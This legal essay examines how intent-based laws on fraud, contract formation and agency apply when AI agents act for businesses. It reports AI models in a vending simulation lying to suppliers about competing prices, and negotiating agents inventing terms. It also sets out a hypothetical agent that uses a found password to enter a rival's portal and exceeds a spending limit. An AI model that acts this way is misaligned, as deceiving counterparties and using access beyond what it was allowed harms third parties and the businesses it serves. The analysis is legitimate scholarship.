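# Where laws written for human actors break down when the actor is an AI agent

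## Where the law asks for a human mind

Many legal rules depend on what a person intended, knew, believed or agreed to. Taking someone else's umbrella is theft only if the taker means to steal it, and a false statement is fraud only if the speaker knows it is false or does not care whether it is. Legislators and judges wrote these rules for humans. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions such as buying, trading, sending messages or running code, without a human approving each step. It can perform the outward act that most of these rules describe, but it is not a person in law, and often no human involved had the required state of mind. Lawyers call the result a responsibility gap, meaning a harm that would be a crime or a civil wrong if a human had caused it, but for which no person meets the law's requirements.

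An invented case shows how many legal rules a single task can involve. A furniture maker gives a purchasing agent access to its email, supplier accounts and electronic signature, and a manager types one instruction, "Cut what we pay for timber." The agent writes to a sawmill that another mill has offered the same boards for 15% less, which is false. The sawmill lowers its price, and the agent signs a two-year supply contract. During the task, it also finds a password in an old email, logs in to a rival furniture maker's trade portal and copies the rival's price list. Nobody told the agent to claim it had another offer, sign a contract or use the password.

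The false offer is a misrepresentation, which may let the sawmill cancel the contract or claim damages, and it is criminal fraud if somebody meant to deceive. The contract depends on whether software can agree to terms, whether the agent had authority to commit the furniture maker, and whose signature it carries. Laws against computer break-ins cover the portal, and trade-secret law may cover the list. If the furniture maker then moves its own prices to match the rival's, competition law also applies.

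The false offer is the most realistic part of the story. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a simulation in which an AI model gets $500, a vending machine and one simulated year to make as much money as it can. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda when it told a competing supplier that its current one charged $1.00, a discount it had requested but not received. The new supplier matched the false price. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7 also lied to suppliers, but GPT-6 Astra never did, so the behaviour varies by model. In *The Phantom Agent*, the legal scholars Gervais and Nay report something similar from a set of 100 simulated negotiations over software licences, in which AI agents invented budget ceilings and cost constraints that were not in their instructions. The emails that Andon Labs quotes are firmer evidence, because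 Gervais and Nay call the pattern consistent but don't say how often it occurred, and an AI coding tool built and ran their experiment with little human direction.

### What a state of mind does in law

Intent does different work in different parts of the law, and Gervais and Nay sort that work into three functions.

In contract law, intent separates promises that courts will enforce from jokes, social plans and idle talk. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 Virginia case, Zehmer signed a paper selling his farm and later said he had been joking. The court enforced the sale regardless of what he privately thought, because his words and conduct would have looked serious to a reasonable buyer.

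In criminal law, intent determines how much blame a person bears and therefore how severely they are punished. The same death can be murder, a lesser homicide or an accident that involves no crime, depending on what the person who caused it had in mind.

In tort, the law of civil wrongs for which the injured person sues, someone who harms another intentionally faces wider liability, has fewer defences and may owe punitive damages on top of compensation. Tort lawyers define intent broadly. In *Garratt v. Dailey*, decided in Washington State in 1955, a boy of five moved a chair as a woman was about to sit down. The court held that he acted with intent if he knew with substantial certainty that she would try to sit where the chair had been, even if he did not want to hurt her.

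Automation affects some of these functions more than others. A legal test that screens only for outward signs can still work when software produces those signs, but blame requires someone who can deserve it.

### The ladder of mental states

Criminal lawyers call the required state of mind *mens rea*, a guilty mind. American statutes once described it with words like "maliciously" and "wickedly", which, as Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* explains, had no fixed meaning. The *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute drafted for state legislatures, replaced them with four terms. Applied to the result of someone's conduct, they run from most to least blameworthy:

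| Mental state | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purposely | Causing the result is the person's conscious object | A roofer throws a brick at a passer-by in order to hit him |
| Knowingly | The person is aware that the result is practically certain | A roofer tips a load of bricks onto a crowded pavement to be rid of them, knowing that they will hit someone |
| Recklessly | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | A roofer knows that people walk below and tosses bricks down without looking |
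| Negligently | The person should be aware of such a risk and is not | A roofer tosses bricks down and never thinks about who might be below |

Recklessness and negligence, the two lower levels, require more than ordinary carelessness. The conduct must be a gross deviation from what a law-abiding or reasonable person would do. Proof of a higher level satisfies a requirement for a lower one. Where a statute names no mental state, the prosecutor must prove at least recklessness. To cover people who avoid finding out, the Code treats someone who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists as knowing it, unless that person actually believes it does not exist.

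The Code is only a model, but legislatures have turned it into law. New Hampshire's *General Requirements of Culpability* makes a person guilty of murder, a felony or a misdemeanour only if he acted with one of the Code's four mental states. Minor violations require no mental state, which lawyers call strict liability.

The furniture maker's manager did not consciously aim to deceive the sawmill and was not practically certain that it would happen. Whether the manager was reckless depends on what they had heard about such systems. Recklessness is easier to establish for someone who had read the Andon Labs results and connected the agent to the company's email anyway than for someone who thought of it as an advanced spreadsheet. Negligence is the easiest mental state to establish, but it is not enough for most serious crimes.

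### Objective and subjective tests

A subjective test depends on what the person actually thought. An objective test depends on how the conduct appears from outside, or on what a reasonable person would have done. Purpose and knowledge are subjective. Negligence is objective, since a person can be negligent about a risk they never noticed. Recklessness combines the two, because the person must have been aware of the risk and also have fallen far below an outside standard. The test in *Lucy v. Zehmer* is objective.

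Subjective tests make cases harder to prove and let some harmful people go, so keeping them needs a justification. The Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that the best one is protecting human liberty. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that the state cannot convict someone of making threats online without showing that the speaker understood to some degree that the statements were threatening. The Court reasoned that a purely objective test would deter lawful speech, because nobody can be sure how a judge will later read a message. For the same reason, critics of public figures are liable for defamation only if they knew that the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

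An AI agent can easily meet the outward part of an objective test. Its email to the sawmill reads like one from a human buyer, and a reasonable seller would take it as an offer to deal. But even an objective test is applied to some person's conduct, and a court can't order anyone to pay unless that person exists.

### Persons, companies and the people around an AI agent

A legal person is anyone or anything that can hold rights and bear duties, such as the right to own property, make contracts and sue, or the duty to pay damages. Humans and companies both qualify. The *Model Penal Code* defines "person" to include corporations and unincorporated associations where relevant. It also defines an "act" as a bodily movement, so software would fall outside its text whether or not it could have a guilty mind.

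AI systems are not legal persons under current US law (AI Frontiers, *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*, 2026). Idaho passed a law to keep it that way in 2022, followed by North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and later Tennessee. Ohio's pending *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from personhood. Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), which criticises such laws as premature. Kentucky legislator Adrielle Camuel also wants to bar people from using AI as a shield from criminal liability (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026).

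These laws change little for now, since AI systems had no rights or duties to lose. Their main effect is to stop judges from recognising AI personhood later. An article in AI Frontiers opposes them, arguing that a capable AI agent with its own assets might respond to fines, and that without personhood a victim may find nobody at fault. The same article concedes that personhood could let the companies behind an agent escape responsibility. The bans also leave a workaround. Gervais and Nay point out that, under the law of several states, an AI system can run a limited liability company, which is a legal person, without continuous human oversight.

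A court cannot hold the AI agent itself liable, so it has to look at the people around it. The developer built the AI system and chose its training data and objectives. The deployer put it into service and decided what it could access and which safeguards surrounded it. The user gave it a task. One company can fill all three roles, or the roles can be divided further. Ayres and Balkin describe one firm training a model, another adapting it and a third selling it as a service. The AI system is not an agent in the legal sense. A legal agent is a person who has agreed to act for another, the principal, under the principal's control, and software cannot give that kind of agreement.

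Companies are the obvious precedent for an actor without a mind. A company cannot intend or know anything on its own, so courts treat the intent and knowledge of its staff as the company's. The Supreme Court approved this for crimes in 1909, in a case against the New York Central railroad, and some later courts have added together what several employees each knew. These rules are fictions, but they rely on thoughts that employees actually had. In the furniture maker's case, no employee had the thought "there is no other offer, and I will say that there is."

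### Three ways a rule can fail

The simplest failure occurs when the actor has no mind that the law recognises. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) lists legal personhood, intent, capacity and knowledge as requirements for criminal responsibility that an AI agent lacks. If the furniture maker's staff also lacked intent, then legally no one lied to the sawmill, even though the false statement had a victim and a beneficiary.

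A rule can also fail when an AI agent, rather than a human, receives the message. Fraud traditionally requires someone to believe the falsehood. Suppose the sawmill's sales desk is itself an AI agent, and it lowers the price after processing the email while every human at the mill is asleep. The mill has lost money, but it is hard to name a person who was deceived. Consumer law has a milder version of this problem. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* observes that disclosure rules assume a human buyer reads the warnings and then decides. That assumption fails when an AI agent does the shopping.

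In other cases, all the knowledge that the rule requires exists, but no one person has all of it. The developer may know from its own testing that the model invents competing quotes. The software firm that deployed it knows that customers let it send email and sign contracts. Only the manager knows that the furniture maker is buying timber this week, and from whom. If one person knew all three things, that person would look at least reckless. Courts that pool employees' knowledge do so within a single company, but here the knowledge is spread across three. Sometimes a developer creates this division itself. The Regulatory Review gives the example of a shopping agent with hidden instructions to favour retailers that share revenue with its developer. The developer knows about the bias but not the particular purchase, and the user knows only about the purchase.

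### Do AI agents have intentions?

Ayres and Balkin start from the premise that AI agents, at least today's, do not intend things as people do. A business might therefore escape liability that depends on intention by replacing an employee with an AI agent. Ayres and Balkin treat the software as a technology that some people use in ways that affect others, and the responsibility at issue is always that of the people using it. Subjective tests are justified by the need to protect people's liberty. That reason does not extend to programs, which have no liberty to lose and cannot be deterred from speaking by fear of liability.

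Gervais and Nay think this is the wrong question. In their account, legal intent is a device judges use to decide who should bear a consequence, not a report on what went on inside a mind. Judges infer it from conduct, impute it to companies and sometimes invent it outright, so it can also apply to conduct with no mind behind it. Gervais and Nay also think that the conduct of AI agents is not random. In 50 trials, they had an agent build a web server with a login system and broke its tools as it worked, with missing components, denied permissions and corrupted settings. The agent kept changing its approach but never switched to a different goal. Courts take it as a sign of purpose when a human defendant works around obstacles like these. *Operational Agency* (2026) makes a related argument, comparing an AI system's pursuit of goals to the policy of a corporation.

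The two positions are closer than this suggests. Ayres and Balkin, whom Gervais and Nay cite as an example of denying the problem on metaphysical grounds, would also let courts ascribe an intention to an AI program where a rule requires one. Both pairs reject personhood and want people and companies to answer for the harm. They differ on how to interpret the agent's conduct. Ayres and Balkin would treat the email to the sawmill as a risk that came true, and would focus on how carefully people designed and used the software. Gervais and Nay would let a court call the email itself intentional for a particular legal purpose and attribute it to the furniture maker.

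Each view has a weakness. An AI agent has no liberty to lose, but the business that pays for its mistakes does, and a strict enough rule could deter that business from lawful uses. Gervais and Nay's view has a different problem, because inferring a state of mind is not the same as inventing one. In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), one of their own examples, a scrap dealer had taken spent bomb casings from a military range and said he thought they were abandoned. The trial judge would not let the jury consider that defence, and the Supreme Court overturned the conviction for that reason. Morissette's guilt depended on what he actually believed. The *Model Penal Code* also refers to actual mental states, using terms such as "conscious object" and "aware". Their account therefore fits contract law very well but fits crimes that require purpose or knowledge badly. They accept part of this,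 writing that punishment presupposes someone who can be blamed and that an AI system cannot be.

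## Contracts made by software

Contract law has less trouble with AI agents than other fields that depend on intent, because it judges agreement by outward conduct rather than private thoughts, as in *Lucy v. Zehmer*. Software can produce the words of agreement, and a court can hold the business using it to those words.

Courts have already applied contract law to much simpler machines. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), the English judge Lord Denning reasoned that the owner of a ticket machine makes a standing offer by holding it out as ready to take money, and the customer accepts by putting money in. The English High Court went further in a 2007 case about insurance software. A broker typed in a customer's details, the program calculated a quote from criteria the insurers had set, and once the customer accepted, it generated a policy. The court held that an insurer had agreed to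 honour such a policy even while unaware that it existed. The Singapore Court of Appeal drew on both cases in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a major ruling on contracts between algorithms.

### The American statutes

US legislatures have written the same result into statute. Their template is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), published by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws in 1999. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. UETA applies where the parties have agreed to deal electronically, and their conduct can show that agreement.

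UETA defines an electronic agent as a computer program or other automated means that someone uses "independently to initiate an action or respond to electronic records", without review or action by an individual. An AI purchasing agent that emails a sawmill clearly fits this definition. The drafters mostly had simpler systems in mind, such as a bookshop's website or a carmaker's computer that sends orders to a supplier's computer. In their official comments, they describe an electronic agent as a tool with no will of its own. But they also thought that AI might one day let programs learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions, and they invited courts to interpret the definition accordingly.

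Under Section 14, the central rule, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14* uses the same words. An electronic agent and a human can also form a contract, which covers the furniture maker's deal if a salesperson at the sawmill answered the email. The furniture maker can't escape the two-year supply contract by arguing that the manager never read it. According to the comments, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. The furniture maker programmed nothing, so its intention has to come from use alone.

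Section 14 removes only one objection, that no human intended the deal when it was made. Ordinary contract law still determines what the terms are and whether a mistake undoes them. Under Section 9, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act, and according to the comments, the acts of a person's electronic agent count as the person's own. Whether the furniture maker is also responsible for a deal outside the job it gave the agent depends on the agency law of actual and apparent authority.

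The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a matching rule, which also applies in New York. Nobody can deny a contract legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, so long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. Congress did not define when an action is attributable, so courts have to decide that under other law.

Section 10 of UETA, which covers errors, protects people who deal with machines better than it protects people who use them. A carpenter who orders from a mill's automated sales system and types 1,000 boards instead of 100 can cancel if the system offered no chance to prevent or correct the error, such as a confirmation screen. The carpenter must also report the error promptly, take reasonable steps to return the boards, and not have benefited from them. The mill cannot remove this right by contract.

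If the carpenter's AI agent makes the same slip, the carpenter loses the right to cancel. The comments call this a system error. The general law of mistake applies unless the two sides had agreed on a security procedure that would have caught the error. When AI agents act on both sides, there is no individual for the right to cancel to protect.

### A model law for systems that surprise their users

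The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), which drafts commercial laws for countries to copy, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. The UN General Assembly's resolution, *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), passed without a vote that December and recommends the text to all states, but a model law binds nobody until a legislature enacts it. More than a hundred jurisdictions have enacted UNCITRAL's earlier electronic commerce texts, according to the UN Information Service (2024).

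The Model Law was written for learning machines, which UETA's drafters had mentioned only as a possibility. It expressly covers systems that operate in a non-deterministic way, so that the same input can lead to different outputs. UNCITRAL's official guide (2025) explains that earlier texts assumed the parties ran their own systems, while the new one assumes they often have little control over the systems they use, which other companies designed and operate.

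Article 7 attributes a system's actions according to any procedure the parties have agreed on. If there is none, it attributes them to the person who used the system for that purpose. To identify that person, a court can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The person need not have known what the system was doing, and a surprising result does not by itself prevent attribution. Under Article 10, a party that breaks a legal rule cannot escape the consequences solely because it used an automated system.

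Article 8 softens this by letting a party disown its system's action if the party could not reasonably have expected the action and the other side knew, or should have known, that the party did not expect it. Suppose the furniture maker's agent orders 10,000 boards a week from a mill that has supplied 100 a week for years. The mill should realise that something has gone wrong, so it could not rely on the order. But if the agent signs a two-year contract at a normal price with a mill that knows nothing about the furniture maker, the mill has no reason for suspicion and the contract stands.

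UNCITRAL made article 8 optional. During the drafting, some thought a special rule was unnecessary and might interfere with national contract law. The drafters also considered a broader rule on how to establish what a party intended or knew when an automated system acted for it. One suggestion was to look at how the system was designed and deployed. They left that problem to judges, although judges in Singapore had already disagreed about it.

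### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market rate

The parties' private thoughts matter when one of them claims to have made a mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a term and the other actually knew it. If the other party didn't know but should have, a court can set the contract aside only if that party also behaved unconscionably, for instance through sharp practice. A mistake about the background to a deal is usually not enough. In *Smith v Hughes* (1871), an English case, a racehorse trainer refused to pay for new oats because he had thought they were old. That belief alone could not release him. He also had to have believed that the farmer was promising old oats, and the farmer had to have known he believed this.

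Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and made about 98% of its market-making trades, which keep an exchange supplied with offers. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed its orders. The program stopped placing them, and the exchange's list of offers thinned out over the next six days. On 19 April the exchange's software flagged two customers who had borrowed ether as possibly unable to repay it, and automatically bought ether for them at the best available price.

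That price came from B2C2, another trader, whose software based its prices on the other offers on the exchange. B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, roughly 250 times the market rate of about 0.04, for times when there were too few offers. B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth some 12 bitcoin, for about 3,093 bitcoin in 13 trades. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

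B2C2 won that claim by four judges to one. The majority held that a contract formed when one algorithm accepted the other's offer, even though no human knew of it. Quoine asked the court to imagine the traders meeting face to face and consider what they would have known and agreed. The majority called this artificial, because the parties had chosen to trade through algorithms and had not negotiated a right to check the terms before being bound.

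The majority looked instead at the programmer's state of mind. B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning it always produced the same output from the same input and could do only what Boonen had programmed it to do. The trial judge had considered what Boonen knew when he wrote the code. The majority also considered what he knew up to the moment of the contract, to catch anyone who later learns of a mistake and leaves the program running to profit from it. The Singapore Court of Appeal asked whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept the offer, and whether he was acting to take advantage of that mistake.

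The majority found that Boonen lacked the knowledge that the defence of mistake required. He had set the fallback price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 in highly unusual conditions, and he thought a trade at that price unlikely. He learned of Quoine's problems only after the trades. The majority also found that the two customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract, which alone defeated the defence at common law.

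Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades and the state of the market. He thought the answer was obvious, because B2C2 had emailed Quoine at 6.15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," he wrote, and using them should not commit people to deals that anyone would recognise as the product of a malfunction. He would have allowed the court to set the trades aside, but not at the expense of an innocent buyer to whom B2C2's software had already resold the bitcoin.

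The majority's rule makes trading predictable because completed trades stand. It also let B2C2 keep a windfall that it had recognised by morning as the result of an error. Lord Mance's rule avoids that result but weakens the certainty that traders on an automated exchange rely on, since anyone who loses badly can argue that no reasonable trader would have made the trade. His rule works best for prices as extreme as these, because at twice the market rate, reasonable traders might disagree about whether anything had gone wrong.

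### When nobody wrote the term

Boonen had typed the number 10 into a program, but an AI agent can agree to terms that no human wrote. Gervais and Nay's simulated negotiations over software licences show how readily this happens. They told one agent to minimise cost, keep its options flexible and obtain access to the source code, and the other to maximise revenue, protect its intellectual property and ensure compliance. They gave neither agent a contract template or a negotiating plan. The agents exchanged messages over a limited number of rounds, with different starting conditions in each session. Gervais and Nay tracked how often new terms appeared, how far each side shifted its position and how many rounds an agreement took.

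All 100 sessions ended in agreement, typically in fewer than half the permitted rounds. The agents wrote provisions, and combinations of provisions, that were in neither side's instructions. They sometimes took a temporary position against their own goal to secure a wider deal.

Gervais and Nay treat the perfect agreement rate as evidence that the agents are reliable enough for the law to hold their users to the results. The rate may also be a weakness, since a buyer that always agrees will sometimes accept a bad deal. They do not report how often new terms appeared or how far those terms differed from what a user would have wanted, and no real business had money at stake. The experiment therefore supports the claim that AI agents invent contract terms, but it does not show how often a company would regret them.

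The majority's test in *Quoine* works badly for an agent like this. Suppose a mill's salesperson means to quote $4 per board but writes "$4 per 100 boards". The furniture maker's agent records in its working notes that the price is probably a typing error, and accepts within a second. The developer that trained the model has never heard of the mill. The deployer only connected the model to email and supplier accounts, and the manager typed one sentence about cutting timber costs. None of them knew of the error or set out to exploit it, so on the majority's wording the mill has to deliver, even though it could have escaped the contract if a human buyer had written the same note.

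The majority limited its reasoning to deterministic programs, so a later court need not extend it this far. But literal determinism is a poor place to draw the line. An operator can set an AI model to give the same output whenever it receives the same input, but this doesn't help anyone predict that output. The important fact about B2C2's software was that a person had chosen its response in advance. The trial judge expected the law to develop, particularly for a computer that could be said to "have a mind of its own". The law firm Kingsley Napley similarly commented that the arguments at trial might have been much harder to resolve if the software had set its own price limits.

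A court could try to stretch the programmer test to cover AI agents. The majority accepted that programmers cannot foresee every mistake and need only have had the type of mistake in mind. A developer whose own tests show that its agent buys at misprinted prices arguably has that knowledge. But the test also requires that only a mistaken person would ever accept the offer, and people accept a purchasing agent's offers for many ordinary reasons.

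Lord Mance's approach applies here without being extended, because it does not depend on how the software arrived at the price. Any reasonable timber buyer who saw the quote would suspect an error. A court could also treat what the agent wrote in its notes as the furniture maker's own knowledge, much as agency law treats what an employee learns at work. That would give the mill its remedy too, but the court would have to count a machine's record as knowledge.

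American law is more favorable to the mill than the *Quoine* majority's approach would be. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of US law by the American Law Institute, a party can escape a contract over its own serious mistake if the other side had reason to know of it. A court would still have to decide who had reason to know, but the mill would not have to prove that anyone meant to exploit the error.

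The furniture maker would have a harder time getting relief if its own agent agreed to an absurd term. The company would have had no belief about the term, and therefore no false belief. The *Restatement* also denies relief to people who bear the risk of a mistake, including those who know their information is limited and go ahead anyway. A manager who lets software sign contracts the manager hasn't read comes close to fitting that description.

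Article 8 of the UNCITRAL model law would help the furniture maker if the other party should have noticed that something was wrong. UNCITRAL explains that this depends on what a reasonable person in that party's situation would have known. If that party is also using an AI agent, the result may depend on whether the reasonable person is assumed to be watching the deal or asleep like the actual people involved. Lord Mance would assume the person is watching. The majority's reasoning suggests the opposite, since the parties gave up their chance to watch.

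The other condition in article 8, that the user could not reasonably have expected the action, may become harder to satisfy as people learn how AI agents behave. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that published incidents of agents exceeding their instructions have put deployers on notice, and that an agent's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk and cannot serve as an excuse. The paper is about carelessness that causes harm, but if judges applied the same reasoning to contracts, a company could rarely claim that its agent's terms were beyond reasonable expectation.

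The same paper treats the legal position as unresolved when an AI agent acts in a way that neither its principal nor its deployer could foresee. It cites a related ruling, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. But that dispute was about information the chatbot gave a customer, and the ruling did not settle what happens when software negotiates a term that nobody on its side wanted.

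Businesses can settle some of this in advance by agreeing when either side may cancel. Quoine thought it had reserved the right to cancel trades based on an "aberrant value" through a risk statement on its website, but the court held that this statement had never become part of the contract. Under the terms that did apply, a filled order was irreversible. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a draft set of standard clauses for businesses that contract through automated systems. The May 2026 version was a working draft that the European Law Institute (ELI) had not yet approved. Clauses like these suit exchanges and regular suppliers, who can agree on them before the first automated order. A sawmill that receives an unexpected email from a stranger's AI agent has no earlier agreement to rely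 on.

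## Agency law: who is bound and who answers

If a human buyer had written that email, the sawmill could rely on agency law, the rules for people who act on behalf of others. It determines when a buyer's signature binds the buyer's company, what the buyer owes that company, and who pays if the buyer harms someone while acting for it. Judges developed most of these rules case by case. American courts often start from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, whose main provisions appear in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006).

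### Two persons, consent and control

An agency relationship requires two persons, the consent of both, and the principal's control over the agent. Paying for someone's work or benefiting from it is not enough. In *Batzel v. Smith*, a 2003 US appeals case, a company had paid $8,000 to sponsor a website whose operator posted an allegedly defamatory email. The sponsor had disclaimed any right to control what the operator published, so it was not the operator's principal and was not liable for the post. DeMott, the Restatement's lead drafter, uses the case in *Agency Law in Cyberspace* to show that control matters as much online as elsewhere.

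An agent owes the principal loyalty and obedience. A buyer acting for a company may not take a commission from a supplier, act for the other side, compete with the company or use its confidential information for their own purposes, unless the company agrees after hearing all the relevant facts. The buyer must also follow lawful instructions and do only what the company has authorised. A buyer who breaks these duties has to compensate the company. A buyer who defrauds or carelessly injures an outsider is personally liable, even when following orders.

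### Why software is an instrument

Only a person can be a legal agent. The Restatement's official comments describe computer programs as, at present, "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", and DeMott compares them to typewriters, calculators and fax machines. Even a child can act as an agent and commit an adult to a contract that the child could not make personally, so software is excluded because it is not a legal person, not because it lacks intelligence. The tribunal in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* took a similar view of the airline's chatbot.

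The words "at present" leave room for change. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) points out that the drafters cited one article for their position and none of the earlier scholarship against it. Kolt cites writers on both sides. Matthew Scherer argues that agency law already expects agents to use their own judgement and sometimes defy instructions, so software that does the same would fit. Simon Chesterman thinks agency law fails in those cases. A principal generally does not answer for acts beyond the agent's authority because the human agent does, so nobody answers for them if software takes the human's place.

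Treating software as an instrument avoids that gap but creates other problems. Outsiders cannot sue the AI agent as they could sue a human buyer. The agent also owes the user no duty of loyalty. A developer can train a model to behave loyally, but the user has no claim against the model when it does not. Finally, the user loses the protection of limited authority, because someone who uses a tool cannot plead that the tool exceeded its instructions.

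### A $500 limit and a $5,000 order

Suppose the furniture maker tells its purchasing agent to restock hinges and spend no more than $500, and the agent orders $5,000 worth. The supplier ships them and sends a bill.

If a human buyer had placed the order, a court would first look for actual authority. An agent has actual authority when the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants the act done. A buyer might reasonably read a vague "$500" instruction as a limit on each order, but not as permission to spend $5,000 at once, so the buyer would have had no actual authority.

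The supplier could still win through apparent authority, which exists when an outsider reasonably believes that the agent has authority and the belief is traceable to something the principal did. In *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison, Inc.* (1917), a record company sent an agent to hire singers for recitals that showed off its recordings. The company had told him to promise payment only out of each recital's revenue, but he hired a singer on ordinary terms. The company had to honour those terms because singers had no reason to suspect such an unusual limit.

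In *CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express* (2006), the court reached the opposite result. A man with an email address at Recovery Express's domain bought scrap railcars from CSX, and his cheque for $115,757.36 bounced. The court held that the address alone did not make it reasonable to believe he could bind the company. Otherwise, it noted, a night watchman with a company email account could sign the same contracts as the president.

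When a human buyer exceeds their authority, someone is always liable. If the buyer had apparent authority, the furniture maker pays for the hinges and can recover its loss from the buyer, who disobeyed. If the buyer had no apparent authority, the supplier can claim against the buyer, who implicitly promised that they had authority.

An AI agent has no belief about its authority that the law recognises. A court could apply the rule by analogy, asking how a reasonable human would have understood the instruction. Apparent authority is easier to adapt, because it depends on the supplier's belief and the furniture maker's conduct. Connecting an AI agent to a company's supplier accounts and payment card gives suppliers stronger evidence of its authority than an email address would. However, as Blycha and colleagues observe, current protocols can establish that an AI agent has technical permission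 to act, but not whether anyone validly gave it legal authority. A user's permission also does not settle whether the agent may enter a website whose owner objects, which is the dispute in *Amazon v. Perplexity*.

Alternatively, a court could skip authority altogether and treat the order as the furniture maker's own. On DeMott's account, a program's malfunction has the same consequences in agency law as any other tool's, even if nobody anticipated it. The choice between the two approaches matters most when the supplier is a stranger:

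| What the supplier had to go on | Authority rules applied by analogy | AI agent treated as an instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Years of similar orders that the furniture maker had paid for | The furniture maker must pay | The furniture maker must pay |
| Only an email from the company's address | It need not pay | It must pay |
| Knowledge of the $500 limit | It need not pay | It probably need not pay, under the law of mistake |

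If the furniture maker knows what happened and keeps the hinges, it approves the order after the fact and has to pay under either approach. If it has to pay for hinges it cannot use, it cannot sue the AI agent for disobeying instructions, as it could a human buyer. It could try suing the company that supplied the agent, but *Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper submitted to the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, notes that providers often cap their liability and require arbitration in their terms of service.

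The furniture maker would have done better to put the limit in its payment system than in an instruction. Desai and Riedl (2026) recommend this kind of solution in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*. They oppose applying agency law directly to software and instead treat it as a list of harms for engineers to prevent. They argue that engineers can do much of this through APIs, the interfaces programs use to request services from one another. A payment interface that rejects any charge over $500 works whether or not the AI agent follows instructions, but it cannot enforce an instruction such as "buy decent hinges". For problems of judgement, Desai and Riedl rely on training models to follow human values, which they think should include an agent's duty of loyalty.

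### Liability for employees

Under respondeat superior, Latin for "let the master answer", an employer is liable for torts that its employees commit within the scope of their employment, even if the employer did nothing wrong. An employee, for this purpose, is an agent whose principal controls, or has the right to control, how the work gets done. The employer is not liable if the employee was on what lawyers call a frolic, an independent course of conduct not meant to serve the employer.

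An AI agent cannot be an employee in this sense, because it is not a legal agent. It also cannot commit a tort, because it owes nobody a duty of care, so the employer has no liability to take on. Suppose the furniture maker asks its AI agent to reduce the electricity bill, and the agent turns off the lights on the loading ramp. A delivery driver falls and breaks a wrist. If a human clerk had carelessly turned off the lights, the company would have to pay, however well it had chosen and trained the clerk. If the AI agent is only an instrument, the driver has to prove that someone at the company was careless.

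A court could apply respondeat superior by analogy. It would ask whether a human who did the same thing would have committed a tort, and whether the act was part of the assigned task. The answer to the second question will usually be yes, since software does not leave its work to pursue personal business. DeMott rejects the comparison between a malfunctioning program and an employee on a frolic, and on that view the furniture maker could not use that excuse. The first question is harder when the tort depends on a state of mind, as fraud does. One objection to the whole analogy is that it would make careful companies pay for a tool's errors, which tort law seldom does with other tools.

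Treating the AI agent as an instrument therefore makes the furniture maker's liability stricter in contract than in tort. The maker may have to pay for hinges it never wanted, however careful it was, while the injured driver gets nothing without proof of carelessness.

### When less control means less liability

Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* uses agency law and the economics of delegation to identify what can go wrong when software acts for people. Kolt does not claim that agency law governs software directly, and warns that applying it naively could reward companies for neglecting their AI agents, because an employer's liability depends on control.

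Many of the problems also arise with human agents, who know things their principals do not, receive instructions that never cover every situation, and pass work on to others. But the usual remedies rely on human motives. Companies offer staff bonuses and threaten to dismiss them, but software does not by default value money or reputation. The philosopher Matthew Oliver, whom Kolt quotes, adds that a program designed to care about its own resources would develop the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to prevent. Supervision is also difficult when an AI agent works faster than people can follow. Other AI agents could supervise it, but they can fail in the same ways.

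Kolt thinks AI agents often cause harm through incompetence, whereas human agents do so through disloyalty. The false offers in Andon Labs' vending-machine simulation fit neither description. The models that lied were good at their task and were making money for their operator at a supplier's expense. More loyalty to the operator would not have helped the supplier. Kolt's proposals allow for this, since they would have AI agents also serve the interests of people other than their users.

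The more autonomous an agent is, the less likely its principal is to be liable for its torts. Oliver also warns that if courts applied this rule to AI, operators could avoid liability by failing to control their programs. The furniture maker could improve its legal position by removing a manager's approval of each action, and some businesses might remove such checks for that reason.

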